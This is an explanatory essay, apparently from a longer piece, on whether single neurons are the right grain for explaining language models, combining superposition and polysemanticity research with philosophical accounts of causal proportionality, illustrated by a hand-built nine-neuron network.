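# Are single neurons the right grain for explaining language models? Polysemanticity, superposition and proportional causes

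## What are a neuron, a feature and a proportionate cause?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before it. Engineers choose its architecture, now nearly always the transformer, but training sets its billions of numerical weights, so nobody has written down how a given model arrives at a given answer. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out. They identify the parts of a trained network, describe what those parts do, and use them to explain the model's behaviour.

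Researchers have traditionally explained networks in terms of neurons. Early work on image networks found neurons that respond to curves, dogs' heads or cars, which gave reason to hope that neurons in language models would be as easy to interpret. Critics object that one neuron often responds to unrelated things (one in an image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars), and that the model spreads any one property of a text over many neurons. Philosophers would call this an objection about grain, which is how finely an explanation divides a system into the variables it cites. A common view among philosophers of causation is that a good explanation cites a cause that is neither too specific nor too general for its effect. The critics argue that a single neuron is too specific in one respect and too general in another.

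### The neuron and the residual stream

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model keeps a running vector, a list of several thousand numbers called the residual stream. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, liken it to an addressable memory that every layer reads from and adds its output to. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from one token's stream to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) block, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

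A neuron, in this literature, is one hidden unit of an MLP block. In the plain form of the block its work takes three steps. The neuron has a fixed list of input weights, and it takes the dot product of these with the residual stream x (after a rescaling step), which yields one number: how far the stream points in the neuron's preferred direction. A nonlinear function f then bends that number. The simplest such function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. What comes out is the neuron's activation, a. The block then multiplies the activation by the neuron's output vector v and adds the product to the stream, along with the products from all the other neurons in the layer:

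a = f(w · x + b)

new x = x + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Training fixes w, b and v, so only the activation changes from one token to the next. A neuron can therefore move the stream only along a single line, and its activation determines how far, if at all.

Most recent models use a gated form of the block, SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two lists of input weights, a "gate" g and an "up" vector u:

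a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). It is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z, and it never falls below about −0.28. If the gate's dot product is 3, SiLU gives 2.86 and the gate is open. The activation is then about 5.7 if the up vector's dot product is 2, and about −5.7 if it is −2. If the gate's dot product is −3 instead, the same two up values give activations of only about −0.3 and 0.3. The gate largely determines whether the neuron is active, and the up vector determines the activation's sign when it is.

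Unlike a plain ReLU neuron, which is never negative, a gated neuron can be strongly negative, and its two signs, or poles, can have different functions. Different texts drive it to each pole, since they lie on opposite sides of u. The effects also differ, because a negative activation adds the output vector in reverse. In a hypothetical example, if v raises the probability of "are" and lowers that of "is", the negative pole does the opposite, and training may put each pole to use in different contexts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied the neurons of an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and found that they exert most of their downstream influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A description that covers only the positive pole can therefore leave out much of what a neuron does.

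### Why neurons and not any other directions

A layer's activations form a vector in a space with infinitely many directions. The neurons are the coordinate axes of that space, which raises the question of why those directions should matter more than any others.

For some vectors, we should not expect individual coordinates to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input to a network. If we multiply every embedding by a random invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights that follow by the inverse of M, the model behaves exactly as before, but the embeddings have entirely different coordinates. The original coordinates were therefore not special, and such a space is said to have no privileged basis. The same argument applies to the residual stream, because every block reads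 from it and writes to it through weight matrices. If we rotate the stream and adjust those matrices to compensate, every output stays the same, so we would not expect the 512th entry of the residual stream, for example, to mean anything.

MLP activations are different because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. If two ReLU neurons have inputs 1 and −1, their activations are 1 and 0. If we instead rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, apply ReLU and rotate back, we get 1 and −1, because the rotated inputs are 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The choice of axes therefore affects what the network computes. A basis that matters in this way is called privileged, and Elhage and colleagues typically reserve "neuron" for the axes of such a basis. The nonlinearity may make training more likely to align meaningful properties with neurons, but it does not guarantee this, and Elhage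 and colleagues regard clean alignment as rare in large language models.

### Features, polysemanticity and superposition

The "meaningful properties" are called features. A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the model represents and uses, such as the text being in French or the subject of the sentence being plural. No definition of the term is generally accepted. Elhage and colleagues consider three and don't commit to any, but they write with one of them in mind. On that definition, a feature is roughly a property that a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron to.

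The word "uses" matters in the definition because a property can be readable from a model's activations without the model using it. Researchers can often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property off the activations, but Millière and Buckner warn against concluding too much when this works. If block letters were thrown into a pond, someone with a good enough instrument could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. To show that a model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations that carry it and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

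Many researchers assume that models represent features linearly, which means that each feature has a direction in the space of activations. If two features with directions W₁ and W₂ are present in amounts x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The familiar evidence comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". In the special case where a neuron stands for a single feature, the feature's direction lies along that neuron's axis.

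Such a neuron is monosemantic. A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. The qualifier "seemingly" is needed because, as Tigges and colleagues point out, whether a neuron is polysemantic can depend on what we count as a single concept, and inputs that look unrelated may turn out to share something once we know the neuron's function.

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. The number of *nearly* perpendicular directions in an n-dimensional space grows exponentially with n, although at most n directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other. A network can use these extra directions if it can filter out the noise caused by their slight overlap.

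For example, a single number h can represent two features if h = x₁ − x₂, so that the features point in opposite directions along one line. Feature 1 is then read back as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h). If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 0.8, the readings are correctly 0.8 and 0. Without the ReLU, the second reading would be −0.8 even though feature 2 is absent. The scheme fails when both features are present. If both have a value of 0.8, h is 0 and so are both readings. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. If each feature appears independently on one input in a hundred, both appear together on one in ten thousand.

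Elhage and colleagues trained small networks of this kind to compress a long vector of features into a short one (h = Wx) and then recover it (x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)). The training penalty was the squared error on each feature, weighted by that feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity, i.e. on how rarely each feature occurs. When the features were common, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles, in a dimension each, and dropped the other three. When they were rare, it represented more than two, despite the interference this caused. In a larger version, with twenty features and five dimensions, a purely linear network never represented more features than it had dimensions, at any level of sparsity. The ReLU network did so increasingly as features grew rarer, at first by arranging less important features in opposed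 pairs like the one above. These results show that superposition can occur in a trained network and can reduce its error, but the networks are toys trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real ones.

If the features in an MLP layer outnumber its neurons, some neurons must help represent more than one feature, which is why superposition is the leading explanation of polysemanticity. Researchers observe polysemanticity when they look at what makes neurons fire, and superposition is one hypothesis about why it occurs. People in the field sometimes use the two words interchangeably, but neurons can become polysemantic without superposition in at least three ways.

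A layer may hold no more features than it has neurons, all at right angles, but along directions that cut across the axes. With two neurons and two features along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), each neuron responds to both features although nothing is short of room. Training may leave things like this because misalignment does harm mainly when two features occur together, and rare features seldom do. The same appearance can arise from sensible computation. A network can multiply two numbers by way of the identity

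xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

and its neurons will then be active for large values of x or of y. A researcher who varies one number at a time will see units that mix two unrelated quantities, when in fact x + y and x − y are just what the calculation needs.

A network may also represent some features nonlinearly, so that no direction corresponds to them. For instance, it might encode information in the length of the activation vector rather than its direction. A list of directions would then miss that information, and the neurons involved would seem hard to interpret.

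A network might also store information without features, as a lookup table does. For example, each memorised item could have an arbitrary binary code, with each neuron representing one digit. Each neuron would then be on for about half of the items, and those items need not have anything in common. Theorists' proofs that this is possible often require extremely large and precise weights, so training is unlikely to produce the pure form, but a model that has to memorise many unrelated facts could conceivably learn a partial version.

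If features are only misaligned with the neurons, rotating the axes would give each feature its own coordinate, but no rotation can do this under superposition because there are more features than coordinates. Superposition probably explains much of the polysemanticity in language models, but a polysemantic neuron is not proof of it.

Researchers designed the sparse autoencoder (SAE) with superposition in mind. They train this second network to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few active units from a dictionary that has many more units than the activations have dimensions. Each unit has its own direction, and researchers hope each will correspond to one feature.

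### Causes as things one could change

So far we have described a neuron as something that responds, but to explain behaviour it must also be a cause. The account of causation that fits this work best is interventionism, whose main proponent is the philosopher James Woodward. According to *Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward 2018), X causes Y in given background circumstances if and only if some intervention that changed the value of X would also change the value of Y.

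According to McDonald's *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, an intervention to test whether X causes Y must set X directly, disconnect X from whatever normally determines it, affect Y only through X, and be independent of any other causes of Y. A barometer falls before it rains, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain, so the needle's position is not a cause of the weather.

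A few lines of code are enough to intervene cleanly on a neural network, which is hard to do in a brain or an economy. An experimenter can stop the computation halfway, overwrite one neuron's activation without changing the others in that layer, and let the model continue. The simplest version is ablation, which sets a unit to zero or to its average value. If a neuron's activation is normally far from zero, setting it to zero pushes the model into a state it rarely enters. Activation patching instead replaces a unit's activation with the one it had on a different input. For example, an experimenter can store an activation while the model processes "The capital of France is", insert it while the model processes "The capital of Germany is", and check whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Berlin".

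Millière and Buckner note that when many neurons each help represent many things, ablating one disrupts more than the function the experimenter is studying, so a drop in performance is hard to interpret.

Woodward's condition is also easy to satisfy, because one pair of values is enough. If ablating a neuron changes the probability of some word by a thousandth, the neuron counts as a cause of that probability. By this measure, a great many neurons are causes of nearly everything a model does, which is true but not very informative. We need a way to say that some true causal claims explain better than others.

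### Proportionality

Stephen Yablo's "Mental Causation" (1992) illustrates proportionality with a pigeon that has learned to peck at red targets and nothing else. The pigeon is shown a scarlet target, and it pecks. Scarlet is a shade of red, so it is correct to say that the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet and also that it pecked because the target was red, but "red" seems the better explanation. According to Woodward's *Proportionality* (2021), the problem with "scarlet" is that it leaves out that the pigeon would have pecked at other shades of red too. "It pecked because the target had some colour or other" is too broad, since the pigeon would not have pecked at a blue target.

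Yablo uses the word *proportionality* for what "red" gets right. In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, he says that a cause should be required for its effect ("nothing less would have done") and enough for it ("nothing more was needed"). The exact version needs three terms. Scarlet is a *determinate* of red, a more specific way of being red, and red is a *determinable* of scarlet. One condition *screens off* another from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had the first been present without the second. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, a survey of theories of proportionality, states the two conditions as follows.

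- A cause is *required* for an effect if none of its determinables screens it off from the effect.
- A cause is *enough* for an effect if it screens off all its determinates from the effect.

In the pigeon example, being red passes both tests, but being scarlet or merely coloured does not. The pigeon would still have pecked if the target had been red but not scarlet, so red screens off scarlet, which is too specific to be required. The pigeon would not have pecked if the target had been coloured but not red, so being coloured does not screen off being red and is too general to be enough.

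Yablo compares a property with a more specific version of it. A neuron's activation is a quantity with a range of values, and it is not obviously a more specific version of a property such as "the text is in French". Woodward's restatement is easier to apply here because it uses variables and their values. In the pigeon example, the variables are PECK, with values {peck, not peck}, RED, with values {red, not red}, and SCARLET, with values {scarlet, not scarlet}. Both colour variables are causes of PECK by Woodward's condition, since some change in each alters what the pigeon does. But a causal claim can still assert a dependence that does not exist, which Woodward calls falsity, or leave out one that does, which he calls omission. The claim that SCARLET causes PECK has the second fault, because the value "not scarlet" covers both crimson and blue, and so the claim leaves out the fact that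 the pigeon pecks at crimson and ignores blue.

Woodward's proportionality requirement is for choosing among causal claims about the same effect that are all true by the basic condition. Other things being equal, we should prefer the claims that more fully describe the actual pattern of dependence. Proportionality therefore comes in degrees, and a claim that does badly on it can still be true.

Woodward's proportionality requirement does not always favour the coarser variable. Suppose one records the exact shade of every target and adds a rule that assigns each shade to "peck" or "not peck". This description has more detail than the question calls for, but with the rule it captures the whole dependence as well as RED does, so it also meets the requirement. The rule is necessary because, for Woodward, an explanation must show the dependence. Being able in principle to derive the stock market's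 behaviour from fundamental physics does not explain that behaviour. Similarly, a complete record of every weight and activation in a language model determines what the model will do, but does not show what the behaviour depends on.

The right grain also depends on the effect being explained. Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* gives the example of a 32-pound picture that falls from a hook that can hold only 20 pounds. To explain why it fell, we need to know only that it weighed more than 20 pounds, but to explain the cost of posting it, we need its actual weight. We therefore have to specify the behaviour to be explained before asking whether a cause is proportionate to it, and the surest way is to state the alternative it is being contrasted with. For example, explaining why a model wrote "Paris" rather than "Berlin" is different from explaining why it wrote the name of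 a city rather than a verb, and a neuron that explains one poorly may explain the other well.

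## How can one neuron be both too coarse and too fine?

A single neuron can be too coarse because it helps represent several features, and too fine because each feature involves several neurons. It can have both faults at once because neurons and features do not match one to one, even though we would expect to fix the first fault with a finer description and the second with a coarser one.

### The argument in premises

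People who study neural networks are familiar with both halves of this picture, which Millière and Buckner describe in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, conclude from polysemanticity that individual activations are "insufficient as units of analysis". Proportionality comes from a different literature. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* surveys how philosophers have used it. The neurons discussed there are in a monkey's brain, and the question is whether the monkey reached for something because it intended to or because of the particular neural activity that realised the intention.

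Nobody seems to have combined the work on superposition and the work on proportionality into a single argument about artificial neurons, so the argument below is a reconstruction from both. Its assumptions about explanation are explicit, which is an advantage because *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns that researchers looking for better units than neurons may be relying on unexamined assumptions about what a good explanation is.

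1. Other things being equal, a cause explains a behaviour better the more it includes of what the behaviour depends on, and the less it includes of anything else.
2. The behaviours we want to explain usually depend on whether some particular feature is present.
3. A typical neuron helps represent several unrelated features, so its activation does not settle which of them is present.
4. A typical feature involves several neurons, so the model can often represent it without a given one of them, and no one of them represents it alone.
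5. A neuron is therefore too coarse (from 2 and 3), because the same activation goes with different behaviours.
6. It is also too fine (from 2 and 4), because the behaviour depends on a pattern of which the neuron is only a part.
7. So a single neuron is seldom a proportionate cause of a behaviour, and a single-neuron explanation, which cites one neuron as the cause, is usually a poor one.

Philosophers disagree about how much is wrong with a disproportionate causal claim. According to *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, some hold that it is false, others that it explains less well, and others only that it is misleading in conversation. The argument requires only that such a claim explains less well, which is Woodward's view.

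A neuron could have either fault, polysemanticity or spreading, without the other. A neuron that was a network's only detector of both cat faces and the fronts of cars would be too coarse but not too fine. If a network had three identical neurons that it used only for French, each would be too fine but not too coarse. The conclusion also applies only to single neurons. A neuron-basis explanation has neurons as its variables but may cite a group of them, and it need not be too fine if it cites the right group.

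### Nine neurons and twelve features

A small hand-made network can show how both faults arise together. It has nine neurons, which we can number on a grid:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

The network represents twelve features, one for each line of the grid. The lines are the rows, the columns and the diagonals, and a diagonal that runs off one edge continues from the opposite edge.

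| Kind of line | Neurons on each line |
|---|---|
| Rows | 1-2-3, 4-5-6, 7-8-9 |
| Columns | 1-4-7, 2-5-8, 3-6-9 |
| Diagonals falling to the right | 1-5-9, 2-6-7, 3-4-8 |
| Diagonals falling to the left | 1-6-8, 2-4-9, 3-5-7 |

Any two lines share at most one neuron. To make the example concrete, suppose that 1-2-3 stands for French, 1-4-7 for legal language, 1-5-9 for dates, 1-6-8 for recipes and 4-5-6 for computer code. An active feature adds 1 to each of its three neurons, and a later part of the network reads each feature back with the formula

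readout = min(1, max(0, sum of the feature's three neurons − 1))

So the readout is 0 when the sum is 0 or 1, and 1 when the sum is 2 or more. This is a case of superposition because there are more features than neurons.

Suppose the input is an ordinary French text, so that French is the only active feature. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 are at 1 and the rest are at 0. The sum for French is 3, and its readout is 1. Nine other features share one neuron with French, so their sums are 1 and their readouts are 0. The remaining two features share no neurons with French, so their sums and readouts are 0, and all twelve readouts are correct.

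They are correct because the formula subtracts 1 before giving a result. If the network only averaged each feature's three neurons, it would output 1 for French and a third for each of nine absent features. Elhage and colleagues give their toy networks an adjustable constant, or bias, which lets the network discard small amounts of interference in the same way when it is negative.

Suppose we cite neuron 1 to explain why the French readout is 1 rather than 0. Neuron 1 is on when the text is French, but it is equally on for legal language, dates and recipes, for which the French readout is 0. The explanation is too coarse because it leaves out what distinguishes French from the other three.

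We can measure how much it leaves out in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If exactly one of the twelve features is active, each with the same probability, identifying it takes log₂ 12 = 3.585 bits. When neuron 1 is on, which happens a third of the time, four candidates remain, and choosing among them takes 2 more bits. When it is off, eight remain, and that takes 3 more. The neuron therefore supplies

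3.585 − (1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 3) = 0.918 bits,

or about a quarter of what is needed.

In *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, Gebharter and Eronen also use information theory to measure proportionality and the related notion of specificity. Specificity is roughly how closely different values of a cause match different values of its effect. They find that proportionality is irrelevant to whether higher-level causes can be autonomous, and they put more weight on specificity. That could be a problem for an argument that starts from proportionality, but a neuron also does badly on specificity, because its two values, on and off, cannot match twelve different outcomes.

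Neuron 1 is also too fine. If we switch it off while the network processes the French text, the sum for French falls from 3 to 2 and the readout is still 1. The same happens with neuron 2 or neuron 3, and the other six neurons were already off, so removing any one neuron changes none of the twelve readouts. If we remove two of the three, the sum falls to 1 and the French readout drops to 0. If we instead start from an input with no active features and switch on neuron 1 alone, each of its four features has a sum of 1 and no readout turns on.

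When at most one feature is active, the French readout depends on whether at least two of neurons 1, 2 and 3 are on. "Neurons 1 and 2 are on" is more specific than that condition, as scarlet is more specific than red, because neurons 1 and 3 would have done just as well. "Neuron 1 is on" is not a more specific version of the condition, because it can be true when the condition is false. It can also be false when the condition is true.

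Losing more neurons does gradual damage. Suppose we permanently remove some neurons and then test the twelve features one at a time. If we remove one neuron, we lose no features. If we remove two, we always lose exactly one, because any two neurons lie together on exactly one line. If we remove three, we lose one feature if the three form a line and three features otherwise. If we remove four, we lose four or six. Millière and Buckner note that early researchers found a similar pattern, called graceful degradation, when they disabled nodes of neural networks at random. A nine-neuron network with one neuron per feature would have only nine features, and it would lose one with each neuron removed.

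### What happens when two features are active

The code works less well when features occur together. In a French legal text, French and legal language each add 1 to neuron 1, which they share, bringing it to 2. Neurons 2, 3, 4 and 7 are at 1. The readouts for French and legal language are correctly 1, but six of the other ten readouts are also 1 when they should be 0. The readouts for dates and recipes are wrong because neuron 1 alone gives each of them a sum of 2. Those for the lines 2-6-7, 3-4-8, 3-5-7 and 2-4-9 are wrong because each line contains one neuron from French and one from legal language, which together also give a sum of 2.

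Two active features cause more false readouts when they have no neuron in common. If a text mixes French with computer code, the neurons in the top two rows are all at 1. Every column and every diagonal crosses both rows, so all nine of those features have a sum of 2 and fire falsely. Only 7-8-9 correctly stays at 0. Of the 66 possible pairs of features, 54 share a neuron and 12 do not, so a pair produces about 6.5 false readouts on average.

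Such a code is useful only if features are rare. If each of the twelve is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about six inputs in a thousand. If each is active on one input in ten, two or more overlap on about a third of inputs, and the readouts are then mostly useless. This fits the finding that toy networks use superposition when features are sparse but not when they are common.

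Elhage and colleagues measure how crowded a feature's direction is by projecting all the other features onto it, squaring the results and adding them up. A total of 1 or more means that some group of other features can activate the direction as strongly as the feature itself does. If we scale the twelve directions in the example to length 1, each overlaps nine others by a third, so the total is 9 × (1/3)² = 1. The three columns together activate any row's direction as strongly as the row itself does. When all three columns are active, every neuron is at 1, just as it would be if all three rows were active instead, so no readout could distinguish the two cases.

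If the formula subtracted 2 instead of 1, it would read every pair of features correctly, and false readouts would begin only with three active features. But the network would no longer tolerate damage. With French alone active, removing neuron 1 would leave a sum of 2, and the readout would be 2 − 2 = 0. The same would happen with either of the other two neurons, so reading French would require all three.

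So the redundancy in the example comes from the choice of readout, not from superposition alone. The other results still hold after the readout changes. Neuron 1 still serves four features, and switching it on alone still triggers nothing. Even if we know that a real model uses superposition and that a given neuron is polysemantic, we have to test whether the model can do without that neuron.

### Three tests

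The example suggests three tests for any unit proposed as the cause of a behaviour, whether a neuron, a group of neurons or something else.

- **Necessity:** if we ablate the unit when the behaviour would normally occur, does the behaviour stop?
- **Sufficiency:** if we activate the unit when the behaviour would not normally occur, does the behaviour appear?
- **Serving one feature only:** does the unit do this work for one feature and no others?

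Neuron 1 fails all three as a cause of the French readout, and each failure is a different way of falling short of proportionality. Harbecke (2021), in *Causal Proportionality as an Ontic and Epistemic Concept*, points out that on Yablo's account a cause must be more than "required" and "enough". The effect must also depend on the cause, so that it would not have happened without it, and the cause must be adequate to produce the effect. The necessity test checks for dependence, and the sufficiency test for adequacy. An explanation that cites an unnecessary unit includes something the behaviour did not need, while one that cites an insufficient unit leaves out something the behaviour needed.

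The test of whether a unit serves only one feature concerns what Woodward calls omission, where a causal claim leaves out a dependence that exists. Neuron 1 has the same activation whether it is on for French or for recipes, but the French readout depends on which of the two is present. A unit can fail this test and still do well on the others. For example, switching on all nine neurons in the layer is sufficient for the French readout, and ablating all nine stops it, but the layer serves all twelve features and so explains nothing about French in particular.

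Harbecke would call the surplus in the nine neurons a failure of *horizontal* proportionality, which requires a cause to be sufficient for its effect but not redundant. Suzie's throwing a stone is horizontally proportional to the shattering of a bottle, but the state of the entire universe when she throws is not, since most of it has nothing to do with the bottle. Horizontal proportionality concerns parts and wholes, and Harbecke shows that it is logically independent of whether cause and effect are equally detailed.

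The group 1-2-3 does much better than neuron 1. Switching on all three neurons produces French, and ablating them removes only French. Each neuron in the group also helps represent three other features, but no other feature loses more than one neuron, so they all remain readable. This result again depends on redundancy. With the stricter readout, ablating the group would destroy French and all nine features that share a neuron with it.

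Passing the tests does not guarantee that a unit is the best one to cite. The pair 1-2 passes all three tests, and so do the pairs 1-3 and 2-3. By Harbecke's horizontal standard, a pair is better than the full group, which has one more neuron than needed. But citing only neurons 1 and 2 leaves out the fact that the readout would have been the same if either one alone had been off. To include that, we have to say that at least two of the three were on. The tests are good for ruling units out, but choosing among those that pass requires a description of the whole pattern of dependence.

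Researchers already use tests of this kind. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits, the parts of a model that a search has tied to some task, on their necessity and specificity. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, which examines what it takes for a unit to have a single meaning, comes closest to the argument from proportionality. It lists five criteria in current use, such as firing on a coherent set of inputs or having a short description, and accepts only two as part of monosemanticity itself: the unit must map onto a single causally relevant variable, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen grain.

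Neuron 1 doesn't map onto a single variable, as required. The group 1-2-3 does, but whether splitting it would help depends on the behaviour we want to explain. Listing the individual neurons doesn't help explain why the network detected French rather than recipes. But to explain why it still detected French after losing neuron 2, we need to know that the other two neurons remained.

The results of a test also depend on which other neurons are on. Neuron 1 triggers nothing when it is on alone. But suppose the input is computer code, so that neurons 4, 5 and 6 are on, and we patch in neuron 1's activation from a French text. The sums for legal language, dates and recipes all rise to 2, so all three fire. French, the only other feature that neuron 1 serves, doesn't fire because its sum is only 1.

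Shared neurons also make it hard to intervene on one feature at a time. Suppose we want to remove the French feature from the French legal text and leave the legal-language feature alone. Setting neurons 1, 2 and 3 to zero also deletes what legal language had added to neuron 1, so the sum for legal language falls to 2, when it would be 3 if French were absent. Geiger and colleagues identify this as a general limitation of standard interventions, which replace a variable's whole mechanism and so cannot isolate quantities spread over overlapping sets of neurons. They define a broader class of interventions that can modify a mechanism instead of overwriting it. In the example, we could subtract 1 from each of the three neurons, which removes French exactly and leaves neuron 1 at 1.

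### Why removing one neuron can mislead

In the French text, ablating neuron 1, 2 or 3 alone has no effect, but ablating all three together takes the readout from 1 to 0. If we measured each neuron's contribution by ablating it alone, the three contributions would add up to 0, although their joint contribution is 1.

Philosophers call this overdetermination: an effect has more than one sufficient cause, so removing any one of them leaves the effect in place. If two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match is enough to burn it down, the forest would still burn if only one of them dropped a match. In the nine-neuron network, no single neuron is sufficient, but each of the pairs 1-2, 1-3 and 2-3 is. Removing any one of these three neurons leaves the other two, which are enough to produce the effect.

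Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has a systematic bias. Most causal methods change a component and look for a change in the output, so when several causes are independently sufficient, the methods can miss some of them entirely. This matters for the argument about grain because a long list of ablations without effects may show that other neurons are compensating for the ones removed, rather than that neurons do little.

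The claim that neuron 1 is "too fine" faces a complication when neurons 2 and 3 are both on, because switching neuron 1 on or off then makes no difference to the French readout. Switching it on therefore fails Woodward's basic condition for causing the readout, and the question of whether it is a proportionate cause does not arise. That question does arise when exactly one of neurons 2 and 3 is on, because the readout then depends on neuron 1.

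Some accounts of causation handle redundancy by allowing such changes of circumstance. *Causes and Explanations* counts one event as a cause of another, roughly, if the effect would depend on it with certain other variables held at suitable values. If we hold neuron 3 off, the French readout depends on neuron 1, so neuron 1 counts as a cause. But neuron 1 is still not a good explanation on its own, because it is only one part of a pattern and also serves three other features.

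A fairer measure of a neuron's contribution averages the effect of removing it over all possible orders of removal. We can remove neurons 1, 2 and 3 in six orders, and in each of them the readout disappears when we remove the second neuron. Each neuron is second in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. A single ablation measures only the effect of removing a neuron first, and in this network the readout never disappears at the first removal.

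Interference can make single ablations misleading in another way. In the French legal text, neuron 1 is the most active neuron in the network, and both features present use it. If we ablate it, French and legal language each keep a sum of 2, so their readouts do not change. Only the false readouts for dates and recipes disappear. An experimenter who relied on these effects would conclude that neuron 1 represents dates and recipes, neither of which is in the text.

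Researchers can ablate neurons in groups instead, but there are too many groups to test them all. Nine neurons form only 36 pairs, but a layer of 10,000 neurons forms almost 50 million, and a feature may involve far more than three neurons. Researchers therefore need another way to choose which groups to test. Once they have a candidate group, they can tell a redundant neuron from an irrelevant one by ablating other members first. With neuron 3 already ablated, ablating neuron 1 destroys the French readout, while ablating neuron 5 still has no effect on it.

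## Is the fault one of grain or of the wrong variables?

Neurons and features do not lie on a single scale of grain, although the argument's description of a neuron as both too coarse and too fine implies that they do. If the argument's premises about neurons are right, the main problem is that a neuron is the wrong variable, and changing the grain alone would not fix that. We can still call neurons disproportionate causes, but only in comparison with other candidates.

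### A part is not a shade

Scarlet is one way of being red, so a scarlet target is enough to make Yablo's pigeon peck, and the only fault in citing scarlet is surplus detail. A neuron is related to a feature more like a brick is to a wall. It is only one part of the feature and isn't enough to produce it, so someone who cites the neuron alone has said too little.

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, separates two ways explanations of the same event can differ in level. On the coarse–fine axis, they describe the same quantity more or less exactly. For example, we could explain a crash by saying that the car was going at 50 mph, or that it was going at more than 30 mph. On the macro–micro axis, one explanation treats a mechanism as a black box and the other describes its inner workings. We could explain why a car accelerated by saying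 that the driver pressed the pedal, or that the pedal moved certain parts of the engine, which moved others. Franklin-Hall points out that proportionality applies straightforwardly only to the coarse–fine axis. The relation between a neuron and a feature, however, is mostly one of part to whole.

Franklin-Hall also has a test for whether two variables describe the same thing at different levels. Variables are *distinct* if every combination of their values is possible. The road's wetness and the driver's mood are distinct, because a road can be wet or dry whether the driver is angry or serene. The two speed variables are not distinct, because a car can't go 50 mph without going more than 30. By this test, a neuron is distinct from a feature it helps represent, since it can be on or off whether or not the feature is present. But taken together, all the neurons that carry the feature are not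 distinct from it, because fixing their activations fixes the feature. Franklin-Hall accepts that many real explanations are mixed cases.

So "too fine" cannot mean what Yablo meant by "too specific". Harbecke's horizontal proportionality fits better because it concerns parts and wholes, but by that standard the neuron is too small to be sufficient. Both halves of the argument then describe omissions. Citing the neuron leaves out which of its features is present and which other neurons the behaviour depends on. A neuron can have both faults because it can respond to several features while carrying only part of each.

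### Divisions that cut across each other

Sorting a pack of cards by suit gives a finer division than sorting it by colour, because each suit falls entirely within one colour. Sorting by rank gives thirteen piles rather than four, but it is not a finer division than sorting by suit. Each pile contains a card of every suit, so no combination of piles gives just the hearts.

Neurons and features can divide a model's states in the same way. Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, and represents two features, French and legal language, each of which is either absent (0) or present (1). The activations are

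A = legal + French

B = French − legal

| Text | French | Legal | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Legal only | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Sorting the four texts by neuron A puts the French text and the legal text in the same group. Sorting them by whether they are French puts the French text with the text that is both French and legal, although A has different values for those two. Neither division refines the other. The same is true of neuron B, since it has the same value for the text with neither feature as for the text with both.

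More precision would not help. We could measure A to ten decimal places and still get exactly 1 for both the French text and the legal one. Less precision would not help either, since recording only whether A is on would also merge the text that has both features with those that have one. What does help is to combine the neurons:

French = (A + B) / 2

legal = (A − B) / 2

These two new variables are made from A and B and carry the same information, so we have changed the variables without making the description finer or coarser. The example has no superposition, but the divisions also cut across each other when there is superposition, as in the network of nine neurons and twelve features.

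### Neurons as badly chosen variables

The rival diagnosis is that neurons are badly chosen variables. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that the relevant variables in a model's computation are generally not neurons or parameters. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit and then discover.

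Woodward has written about how to choose variables. He treats it as a question of means and ends: a choice is good if it serves the aim of the inquiry, which for him is causal explanation. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists Woodward's seven criteria, and four of them bear directly on neurons. We should prefer variables that

- are well-defined targets for interventions,
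- can be manipulated independently of one another,
- have unambiguous effects when we manipulate them,
- enter into causal relationships that stay stable when background conditions change.

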